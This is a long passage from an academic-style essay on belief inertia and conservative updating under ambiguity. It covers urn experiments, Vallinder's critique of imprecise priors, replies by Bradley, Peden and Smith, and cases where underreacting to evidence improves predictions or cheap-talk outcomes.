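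After one white ball, for example, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first urn from 0.6 to 0.78. Someone who moves 41 per cent of the way on the stretched scale says 0.68. If half of a group does this and the other half stays at 0.6, the average answer is 0.64. Conservative updating with a δ of almost 0.8 would produce the same average, even though nobody in the group updates that way.

The experiment is therefore evidence against a constant degree of conservatism, since an agent with any δ below 1 should adjust its beliefs a little after every draw. Henckel and colleagues suggest that many people keep a belief until the evidence against it is strong enough to pass a kind of statistical test. Such a person might ignore three weak reports and then change their mind sharply after the fourth.

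The finding also makes it harder to attribute stickiness to ambiguity, because Henckel's participants knew the odds exactly and still held on to their old answers. To show that ambiguity makes people stickier, an experimenter needs a comparison group that faces known odds, as in the experiments by Epstein and Halevy and by Moreno and Rosokha. Li and Wilde compared people's attitudes to known and unknown odds, but did not make that comparison when they measured sticky guesses.

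### Why the results conflict

The sharpest disagreement, between Moreno and Rosokha's overreaction and Li and Wilde's sticky guesses, is partly due to a difference in measurement. Moreno and Rosokha measured the response to new draws after allowing for the strength of the first opinion. Li and Wilde measured how close people came to the observed share. Someone with Moreno and Rosokha's estimates for the ambiguous urn goes from 0.48 to 0.72 after three black draws. The observed share of black is 1, so this is 47 per cent of the way towards it. A Bayesian with the same first opinion goes to 0.68, which is 39 per cent of the way. By Li and Wilde's measure both would look sticky, although the first person overreacts compared with the Bayesian.

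The tasks also differed. Li and Wilde's participants saw one ball at a time and stated a number, which they could easily leave unchanged. Moreno and Rosokha's students saw three marbles at once and chose between payments, so the researchers had to infer their beliefs from prices. Neither task is obviously the better model of how an investor or a doctor makes decisions. Baillon, Bleichrodt and co-authors studied learning under ambiguity with a task closer to ordinary decisions, using newly listed companies whose shares had no trading history.

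The kind of evidence also matters. Draws from a fixed urn gradually reveal its contents, and in Frankfurt the discount for ambiguity disappeared as people saw more draws. A report of unknown accuracy is harder to interpret, and in Toronto fewer people updated like Bayesians when they also had to judge how accurate the report was. Ambiguity aversion that fades with one kind of evidence may therefore not fade with the other.

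Weak incentives could push the results in either direction. In Rotterdam, a person who ignored the better hedge lost about five cents on average, which might be too little to justify the effort of finding it. A larger difference would have made mistakes more costly, but it would also have led some people who dislike ambiguity only a little to accept it for the extra money. Bleichrodt and colleagues kept the difference small for that reason, but they may still have counted some mildly averse people as neutral.

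## Judging whether an unmoved preference is reasonable

People in experiments often keep a choice or an opinion after relevant news, but this doesn't settle whether they should have changed it. The most serious objection to stickiness is that some sets of priors never respond to evidence. Philosophers usually adopt sets of priors because a single number seems too definite when the evidence is thin. But according to the objection, a set wide enough to fully reflect how thin the evidence is will still not respond once there is ample evidence.

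### From one coin to nearly every belief

The philosopher James Joyce defends sets of priors on the evidentialist ground that beliefs should rest only on evidence. Suppose an urn holds 100 marbles and someone knows nothing about their colours. A Bayesian who splits belief evenly between "black" and "not black" gives black a probability of 1/2, while one who splits it evenly among the eleven basic colour words of English gives black 1/11. The evidence favours neither split, so Joyce thinks that anyone who settles on a single probability goes beyond what they know.

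Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* (2018), argues that this reasoning proves far too much. The argument has five premises.

1. A rational agent's set contains every probability distribution compatible with its evidence, and no others.
2. Which distributions are compatible with given evidence is an objective matter and doesn't vary from agent to agent.
3. The first premise also applies before the agent has any evidence. Nobody is ever in that position, but the initial set represents the agent's standards for interpreting evidence, so it has to obey the same rule.
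4. Without evidence, almost the only constraints are conditional ones. For example, the probability of rain, given that its chance is 0.3, should be 0.3. Such constraints leave open how likely that chance is, so the probability of any contingent proposition (one that logic neither guarantees nor excludes) can be anything between 0 and 1.
5. The agent updates prior by prior.

Vallinder concludes that the range for any proposition remains 0 to 1 unless the agent's evidence logically entails the proposition or its negation.

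Vallinder gets from the premises to this conclusion by considering how the agent might narrow a range. It could learn an objective chance, but people mostly learn chances from frequencies, and a coin of unknown bias already shows that frequencies don't help. It could reason from physical symmetry, but an evenly weighted coin has an even chance of heads only if its size and the time of day make no difference. The physical theory behind that assumption is contingent, so the theory's probability also ranges from 0 to 1. The agent can't defer to experts either, because it is equally unsure who is an expert.

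A more direct argument starts from evidence E that neither entails nor contradicts a hypothesis H. The fourth premise allows one prior that assigns a probability near 1 to "E is true and H is false" and another that assigns a probability near 1 to "E and H are both true". After updating on E, the first still gives H a probability near 0 and the second a probability near 1.

Joyce accepts inertia for the coin because "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". Someone who knows nothing about a coin also has no view about how tosses should change their opinion. Vallinder finds this tolerable for one artificial coin, but not if it extends to nearly everything a person believes. An agent with such widespread inertia could still judge four heads in a row more likely than five. But suppose a friend loves spicy food and has ordered a very hot curry a few times this year. The agent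 could not say that the friend is less than 90 per cent likely to order it tonight.

Vallinder also thinks that inertia is worse for sets of priors than stubbornness is for a Bayesian. A permissive theory may allow a Bayesian to adopt a very stubborn prior for the coin, but even that prior eventually approaches the truth. An evidentialist who uses a set of priors must include all the stubborn ones at once, and the set as a whole never approaches the truth.

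### Which priors does an absence of evidence allow?

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. A prior is partly a standard for interpreting evidence. Under one prior, a run of heads is a reason to expect heads, while under another it is a reason to expect tails. The agent starts with no evidence against the second standard, but only because it has no evidence at all, and that is a strange reason to adopt it.

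In Vallinder's own example of the friend and the curry, most people would call probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 unreasonable, although nobody knows of an objective chance or a physical symmetry that excludes them. If that judgment is right, some ways of responding to evidence are unreasonable in themselves, and the initial set should leave out priors that lead to those responses. An evidentialist could then reject the fourth premise and hold that there are simply facts about which initial sets are rational.

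Vallinder has two answers. The first is that objective Bayesians say much the same about single priors, and Joyce criticised them for going beyond the evidence. The parallel is imperfect, since an objective Bayesian must defend one distribution as correct, while the evidentialist only has to defend excluding some. The second answer, which is harder to rebut, is that anyone who appeals to facts about rational sets still has to show that none of those sets is inert.

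Vallinder applies the same strict standard to threshold updating, so that discarding a prior because it predicted badly goes beyond the evidence if the data did not logically exclude it. This standard is very narrow. If one hypothesis made the data a billion times less probable than another did, the data count against it on almost any account of evidence, and ignoring this isn't obviously more respectful of the evidence than taking it into account.

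The argument therefore succeeds against a strict evidentialist who lets only logic and known chances exclude a prior. Vallinder agrees that it is not an objection to sets of priors as such. But it removes one common defence of a stuck preference. Someone who keeps a stubborn prior in their set only because nothing has strictly ruled it out would have to do the same for almost every other belief they hold.

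### Leaving out the stubborn priors

Bradley replies by distinguishing two kinds of ignorance. Someone who knows only that two propositions are labelled A and B, and not what they mean, can't say how learning A should affect the probability of B, so inertia is the correct response. But someone who knows that A and B describe two tosses of the same coin can use Walley's set of priors, which excludes those that respond too slowly to evidence, so the set's probabilities change as tosses are observed. Vallinder's conclusion doesn't apply to this set because it violates the fourth premise. The set allows any probability between 0 and 1 for the next toss but limits the probability of some combinations of tosses.

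The capped set keeps much of what attracted evidentialists. Bradley illustrates this with a puzzle from Bas van Fraassen about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. A Bayesian who divides the possible side lengths into two equal bands gives a side of at most 1 metre a probability of 1/2. One who divides the possible face areas into four equal bands gives the same cubes a probability of 1/4. The capped set gives these cubes a probability range of 0 to 1 under either description. With a cap of 2, if eight of the first ten cubes have sides of at most 1 metre, the range for the next one becomes 0.67 to 0.83, again under either description. The agent can therefore learn without deciding whether length or area is the natural description.

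The cap must apply to the right quantity. Keeping the two parameters of each prior's beta distribution within a fixed ratio of each other limits only where the priors for the coin start, and Vallinder's theorem shows that such a set of priors never becomes more precise than its initial range. Vallinder's suggestion that such a set would learn therefore appears to be a slip.

Bradley gives up the idea that evidence alone determines the set. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart object that any particular cap is arbitrary, so an evidentialist who wants one correct set must include every learning prior, however slowly it responds to evidence. Bradley answers that the agent could also require a given body of evidence to raise the lowest probability to at least some positive figure. If ten heads in ten tosses must raise it to at least 1/2, the cap is 10; if only to 1/10, the cap is 90. The agent still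 has to choose the figure. Vallinder reaches a similar position, suggesting that caution about drawing conclusions may be partly a matter of taste.

Sarah Moss, whose work Bradley discusses, proposes that rationality constrains a set of priors as a whole and not just each member. The uncapped set for the coin shows why this might be right. Every prior in it would eventually converge on the coin's bias, and removing any one of them would leave the set just as inert, so no single prior causes the inertia. Bradley objects that a cap is a condition that each prior passes or fails by itself. He adds that some sets with a range of 0 to 1 allow learning, so a wide range alone does not prevent it.

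These positions are closer than they look, because requiring some cap restricts the set as a whole, while any particular cap admits or excludes each prior individually. But if Moss is right, we cannot use evidence to decide whether a given prior belongs in the set. A prior as firm as one based on 5,000 earlier tosses would be allowed under a cap of 10,000 but not under a cap of 100, and an agent would learn with either cap.

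### Changing the updating rule or the model of belief

An evidentialist could instead keep every prior that the evidence allows and reject Bayesian updating. William Peden defends this option in *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, using a theory by the philosopher Henry Kyburg in which probabilities come from known frequencies in relevant classes of things. Someone who knows only that 90 to 95 per cent of swans are white gives the next swan a probability of being white in that range. If they learn that it is Australian, and that 1 to 5 per cent of Australian swans are white, they use the range for Australian swans instead, because that class is narrower.

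When an agent knows nothing, its probability interval is [0, 1]. A more precise interval replaces a vaguer one if the two don't conflict, and no interval conflicts with [0, 1], so any informative frequency ends the inertia. In Peden's tarot deck example, an agent that learns that 90 per cent of the cards are Fools narrows its interval from [0, 1] to exactly 0.9, even if it has no evidence that the draw is random.

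An agent betting on a coin can use a sample to estimate the frequency of heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. If the agent accepts that estimate, a bet that pays 10 on heads is worth about 4.7 in the worst case instead of nothing. With a 99 per cent interval, it is worth about 4.6. The agent has to choose here too, because how much confidence is enough depends on the context.

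Peden admits several drawbacks. An agent using the method accepts conclusions that later evidence may overturn, which makes the method bolder than prior-by-prior updating. The agent may have to recalculate from its whole stock of evidence whenever it learns something. And because its new probabilities need not match its earlier conditional probabilities, it cannot use its current beliefs to work out which odds it will accept later. Peden concludes that Kyburg's probabilities are unattractive as a guide for ideally rational decisions. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to justify a preference between bets, since the agent's later choices may again conflict with its earlier plans.

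Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, changes the model of belief itself. The agent has one unit of belief and may give part of it to a set of possibilities without dividing that part among the members. Its degree of belief in A is the total amount given to A and to everything that implies A:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over every B contained in A

Alice is one of three women among six suspects. With no evidence, the agent assigns its full weight of 1 to the set of all six, so it has zero belief that a woman did it and zero belief that a man did. A witness then reports that it was a woman. The agent thinks this testimony deserves a weight of 0.8, so it moves 0.8 to the set of women and leaves 0.2 on the set of all suspects. Its belief that a woman did it rises to 0.8, but its belief that Alice did it stays at zero. Smith thinks this is exactly right, because the testimony is definite but doesn't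 concern Alice more than the other two women.

Suppose an independent witness then names Alice, with a weight of 0.6. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights from the two reports and assigns each product to the suspects that the reports have in common. Alice now has a weight of 0.6, the set of women 0.32 and the set of all suspects 0.08, so the total belief that a woman did it is 0.92. The agent has learned despite starting from complete ignorance. If it prices bets by these degrees of belief, its price for a bet that pays 10 if a woman did it rises from 0 to 8 after the first report and to 9.2 after the second.

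Smith argues that belief functions also avoid dilation. In an example from Roger White with the same structure as the coin toss and the fight, Dempster's rule leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, whereas updating every prior widens it to a range. But the rule has the same odd effect here as it had on the boxer's chances. Whichever result the agent sees, its belief in a proposition it knew nothing about rises to 1/2.

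The model also takes the weights of 0.8 and 0.6 as given. Smith allows observed frequencies to justify ordinary probabilities, but the agent must still decide how definite a belief a given number of tosses justifies. Bradley's cap was meant to answer that question.

### When moving less improves predictions

An agent that keeps its preference because it doubts a source or expects its environment to change may be responding properly to everything it knows. More surprisingly, an agent that gives new evidence too little weight without such a reason can sometimes do better than a Bayesian.

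Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent whose new belief is a weighted average of its old belief and the Bayesian update, as in Kovach's formula. The agent sees repeated draws from one unchanging process and considers several models of it, all of which may be wrong. A Bayesian usually becomes certain of whichever single model is closest to the truth. Bervoets and colleagues prove that this agent's predictions instead approach those of the mixture of models closest to the truth. The result requires the weight on each new update to shrink as data accumulate, but slowly enough that learning never stops, as with a weight of 1/n after n observations.

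Suppose an event happens with a chance of 2/3, but the agent considers only two models, which put the chance at 3/4 and 1/4. The Bayesian ends up certain of the first model. The conservative agent ends up with a belief of 5/6 in the first model and 1/6 in the second, which together predict exactly 2/3. If both agents initially think the two models equally likely, they both prefer a sure payment of 7 to a bet that pays 10 if the event happens. The Bayesian later switches to the bet because it values the bet at 7.5. The bet's true expected value is only 6.67, so the conservative agent is right to stay with the sure payment.

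The same idea applies to more realistic errors. In another of the paper's examples, an agent thinks diet and sleep affect health independently, when diet also affects sleep. No single model of this kind fits, but a mixture of them can reproduce the connection between diet and sleep. The conservative agent therefore learns to predict correctly, but the Bayesian does not.

Better predictions do not always mean better beliefs about the underlying question. In the next two examples, the agent wants to know whether X or Y is true. X is true, and a particular signal appears two-thirds of the time.

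| How often the agent expects the signal | Bayesian's final belief in X | Conservative agent's final belief in X |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 if X is true, 9/10 if Y is true | 0 | 7/24 (0.29) |
| 9/10 if X is true, 1/10 if Y is true | 1 | 17/24 (0.71) |

In the first row, the agent has the meaning of the signal backwards. Conservatism keeps it from becoming certain of something false, though it would still rather bet on Y. In the second row, the agent interprets the signal correctly but overestimates its strength. The Bayesian learns the truth, while the conservative agent can forever prefer a sure 8 to a bet of 10 on X. An outsider who saw only that the agent never changed its preference, however much data arrived, could not tell whether conservatism was keeping it from false certainty or from learning the truth.

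The benefit also depends on how the agent underreacts. Bervoets and colleagues consider a similar rule that weakens the evidence by raising its likelihood to a power below 1. In the long run, an agent who uses this rule becomes certain of the same single model as a Bayesian, so slow learning alone doesn't provide the benefit.

Favouring evidence that agrees with one's current opinion can be worse. In the earlier example, where the event has a chance of 2/3, suppose the agent gives agreeable observations three times the weight of disagreeable ones. If it starts out favouring the worse model, its belief in the better one can settle at 0.3. It then predicts a chance of only 0.4 and would bet against an event that is more likely than not.

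### When an adviser knows that you will underreact

Another possible benefit arises when the evidence comes from someone with an interest in the decision. Economists call communication cheap talk when messages are free to send and nobody can verify them. Lee, Lim and Zhao (2023), in *Cheap talk with prior-biased inferences*, show that when the receiver leans towards its prior, total welfare can exceed the maximum possible with an unbiased receiver. The bias weakens the link between the message and the response without distorting the message. Bervoets and colleagues cite the result as a case in which a non-Bayesian receiver elicits more information.

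For example, in a simple version of the standard model, a quantity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to choose a number equal to this quantity, but the adviser wants the number to be 0.1 higher. The adviser is tempted to exaggerate, so the most it can credibly report is whether the quantity is "low" or "high".

| | Bayesian receiver | Conservative receiver, δ = 0.2 |
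|---|---|---|
| Where "high" begins | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Choice after "low" | 0.150 | 0.233 |
| Choice after "high" | 0.650 | 0.633 |
| Receiver's average squared error | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |

The conservative receiver's responses reduce the adviser's incentive to say "high", so the two messages divide the possibilities more evenly and carry more information. If the receiver responded fully to these messages, its average squared error would be 0.0278. It loses part of the benefit of the extra information by underreacting, but it still does better than the Bayesian, and the adviser gains too.

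The gain disappears if the adviser expects a full response. After hearing "high", the receiver would do better to choose 0.667 than 0.633, but an adviser who foresaw this would start exaggerating again. So underreaction helps here only as a policy that the adviser knows about. It doesn't make the receiver's opinion about the quantity more accurate, and it doesn't help someone whose evidence comes from an urn.

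### What carries over to sets of priors

Both results concern agents with a single belief, and they give little support to a maxmin agent that updates every prior. Suppose such an agent considers only the chances 3/4 and 1/4 when the true chance is 2/3, and its priors give 3/4 a probability anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Under prior-by-prior updating, all of these priors converge to certainty that the chance is 3/4. The agent then values the bet at 7.5 and makes the same mistake as the Bayesian, despite having many priors, because they all rely on the same wrong models.

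If the agent instead updated each prior conservatively, with shrinking weights, every prior would end up predicting 2/3. The theorem carries over in that sense, but the agent's ambiguity would disappear and the value of the bet would rise from 4 to 6.67. The theorem therefore supports a more accurate response to the data, which in this case changes the bet's value.

Conservatism does not remove inertia either. The theorem applies only to priors that give every model positive probability, which excludes a prior that is certain of 1/4. Bayes' rule leaves that prior unchanged, and so does averaging it with its identical update. If the set contains this prior, the agent will value the bet at 2.5 however much evidence arrives. It would still be correct to prefer the sure 7, but only by luck, since it would also refuse to buy the same bet for 3, a clear bargain.

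The cheap-talk result concerns a conservative receiver, who responds less to every message. A maxmin agent who thinks a message might be worthless ignores good news about its bet but may respond strongly to bad news. This one-sided response would change an adviser's incentives, so the welfare gain needs a separate argument for a maxmin agent.

### A doubtful source

In the drug trial, the analyst may be guessing or may be right up to 90 per cent of the time. After a favourable report, the maxmin agent still values the bet on success at 5 and prefers a sure 6, while the Bayesian switches to the bet.

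If the analyst has no track record, the agent's choice is defensible as a limit on which bets to accept. It is harder to defend as an opinion about the drug, because the agent would treat the analyst as 90 per cent reliable if the analyst had predicted failure. Anyone who asks this agent for advice rather than a bet should want the whole range of 0.5 to 0.9.

The judgement changes if the analyst has a track record. Suppose 80 of the analyst's last 100 predictions were right. That record is about four billionths as probable if the analyst's accuracy is 0.5 as it is if the accuracy is 0.8, and less than a tenth as probable for any accuracy below 0.7. With a threshold of one tenth, the agent would therefore value the bet at more than 7 and should take it. The agent would need a reason to think that this prediction is unlike the others to stay with the sure payment, for instance that the analyst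 has just bought shares in the company.

### A changing process

After seeing black in 60 per cent of a million draws from the changing urns, Epstein and Schneider's agent still prefers betting on a fair coin to betting on black. This preference is coherent, but whether it is reasonable depends on why the agent gives past administrators so little weight in judging the next one.

The record is evidence about the administrators as well as about the ball they cannot replace. If the share of black has been close to 60 per cent in every batch of a thousand draws, the next administrator would have to behave quite differently from the average of the earlier ones for the chance of black to be only 2/5. The agent may have reason to fear this, for example because the next administrator may profit when the agent loses, or because someone may have changed the instructions. Without such a reason, an agent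 who says "the next one might be different" could dismiss any record in the same way, and would be like Vallinder's agent, who can learn almost nothing.

The results on conservative learning don't help here, because Bervoets and colleagues assume that every observation comes from the same process. An agent that gives less and less weight to new data will be slow to notice when the process changes.

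### A stable process with ample data

Suppose an agent knows that an urn's contents never change, and 60,000 of 100,000 draws have been red. If the agent still prefers a known 55 per cent chance of winning to a bet on red, neither doubt about the source nor fear of change can explain the choice.

A set of learning priors could still produce the unchanged preference, but only with a cap on stubbornness of more than about 9,000. The agent would have to take seriously a prior as firm as one based on 9,000 earlier draws, almost none of them red. Nothing supports that much resistance unless those draws happened, in which case the agent should produce them and include them in the record.

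The possibility that all the agent's models are wrong doesn't justify an unmoved preference either. Conservative updating helps in that case because a mixture of wrong models can match the observed frequency, but an agent who benefited in this way would expect red about 60 per cent of the time and take the bet. The only good defence left is that the draws concern a different question from the bet, as when an observer reports only whether each ball is black and the bet is on red or yellow.

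It helps to ask the agent, before any more draws, what record would change its preference. An agent whose priors update slowly can name a number of draws. With a cap of 20,000, for example, about 220,000 draws at the same frequency would be enough. If no record would be enough, the agent has an inert set of priors.
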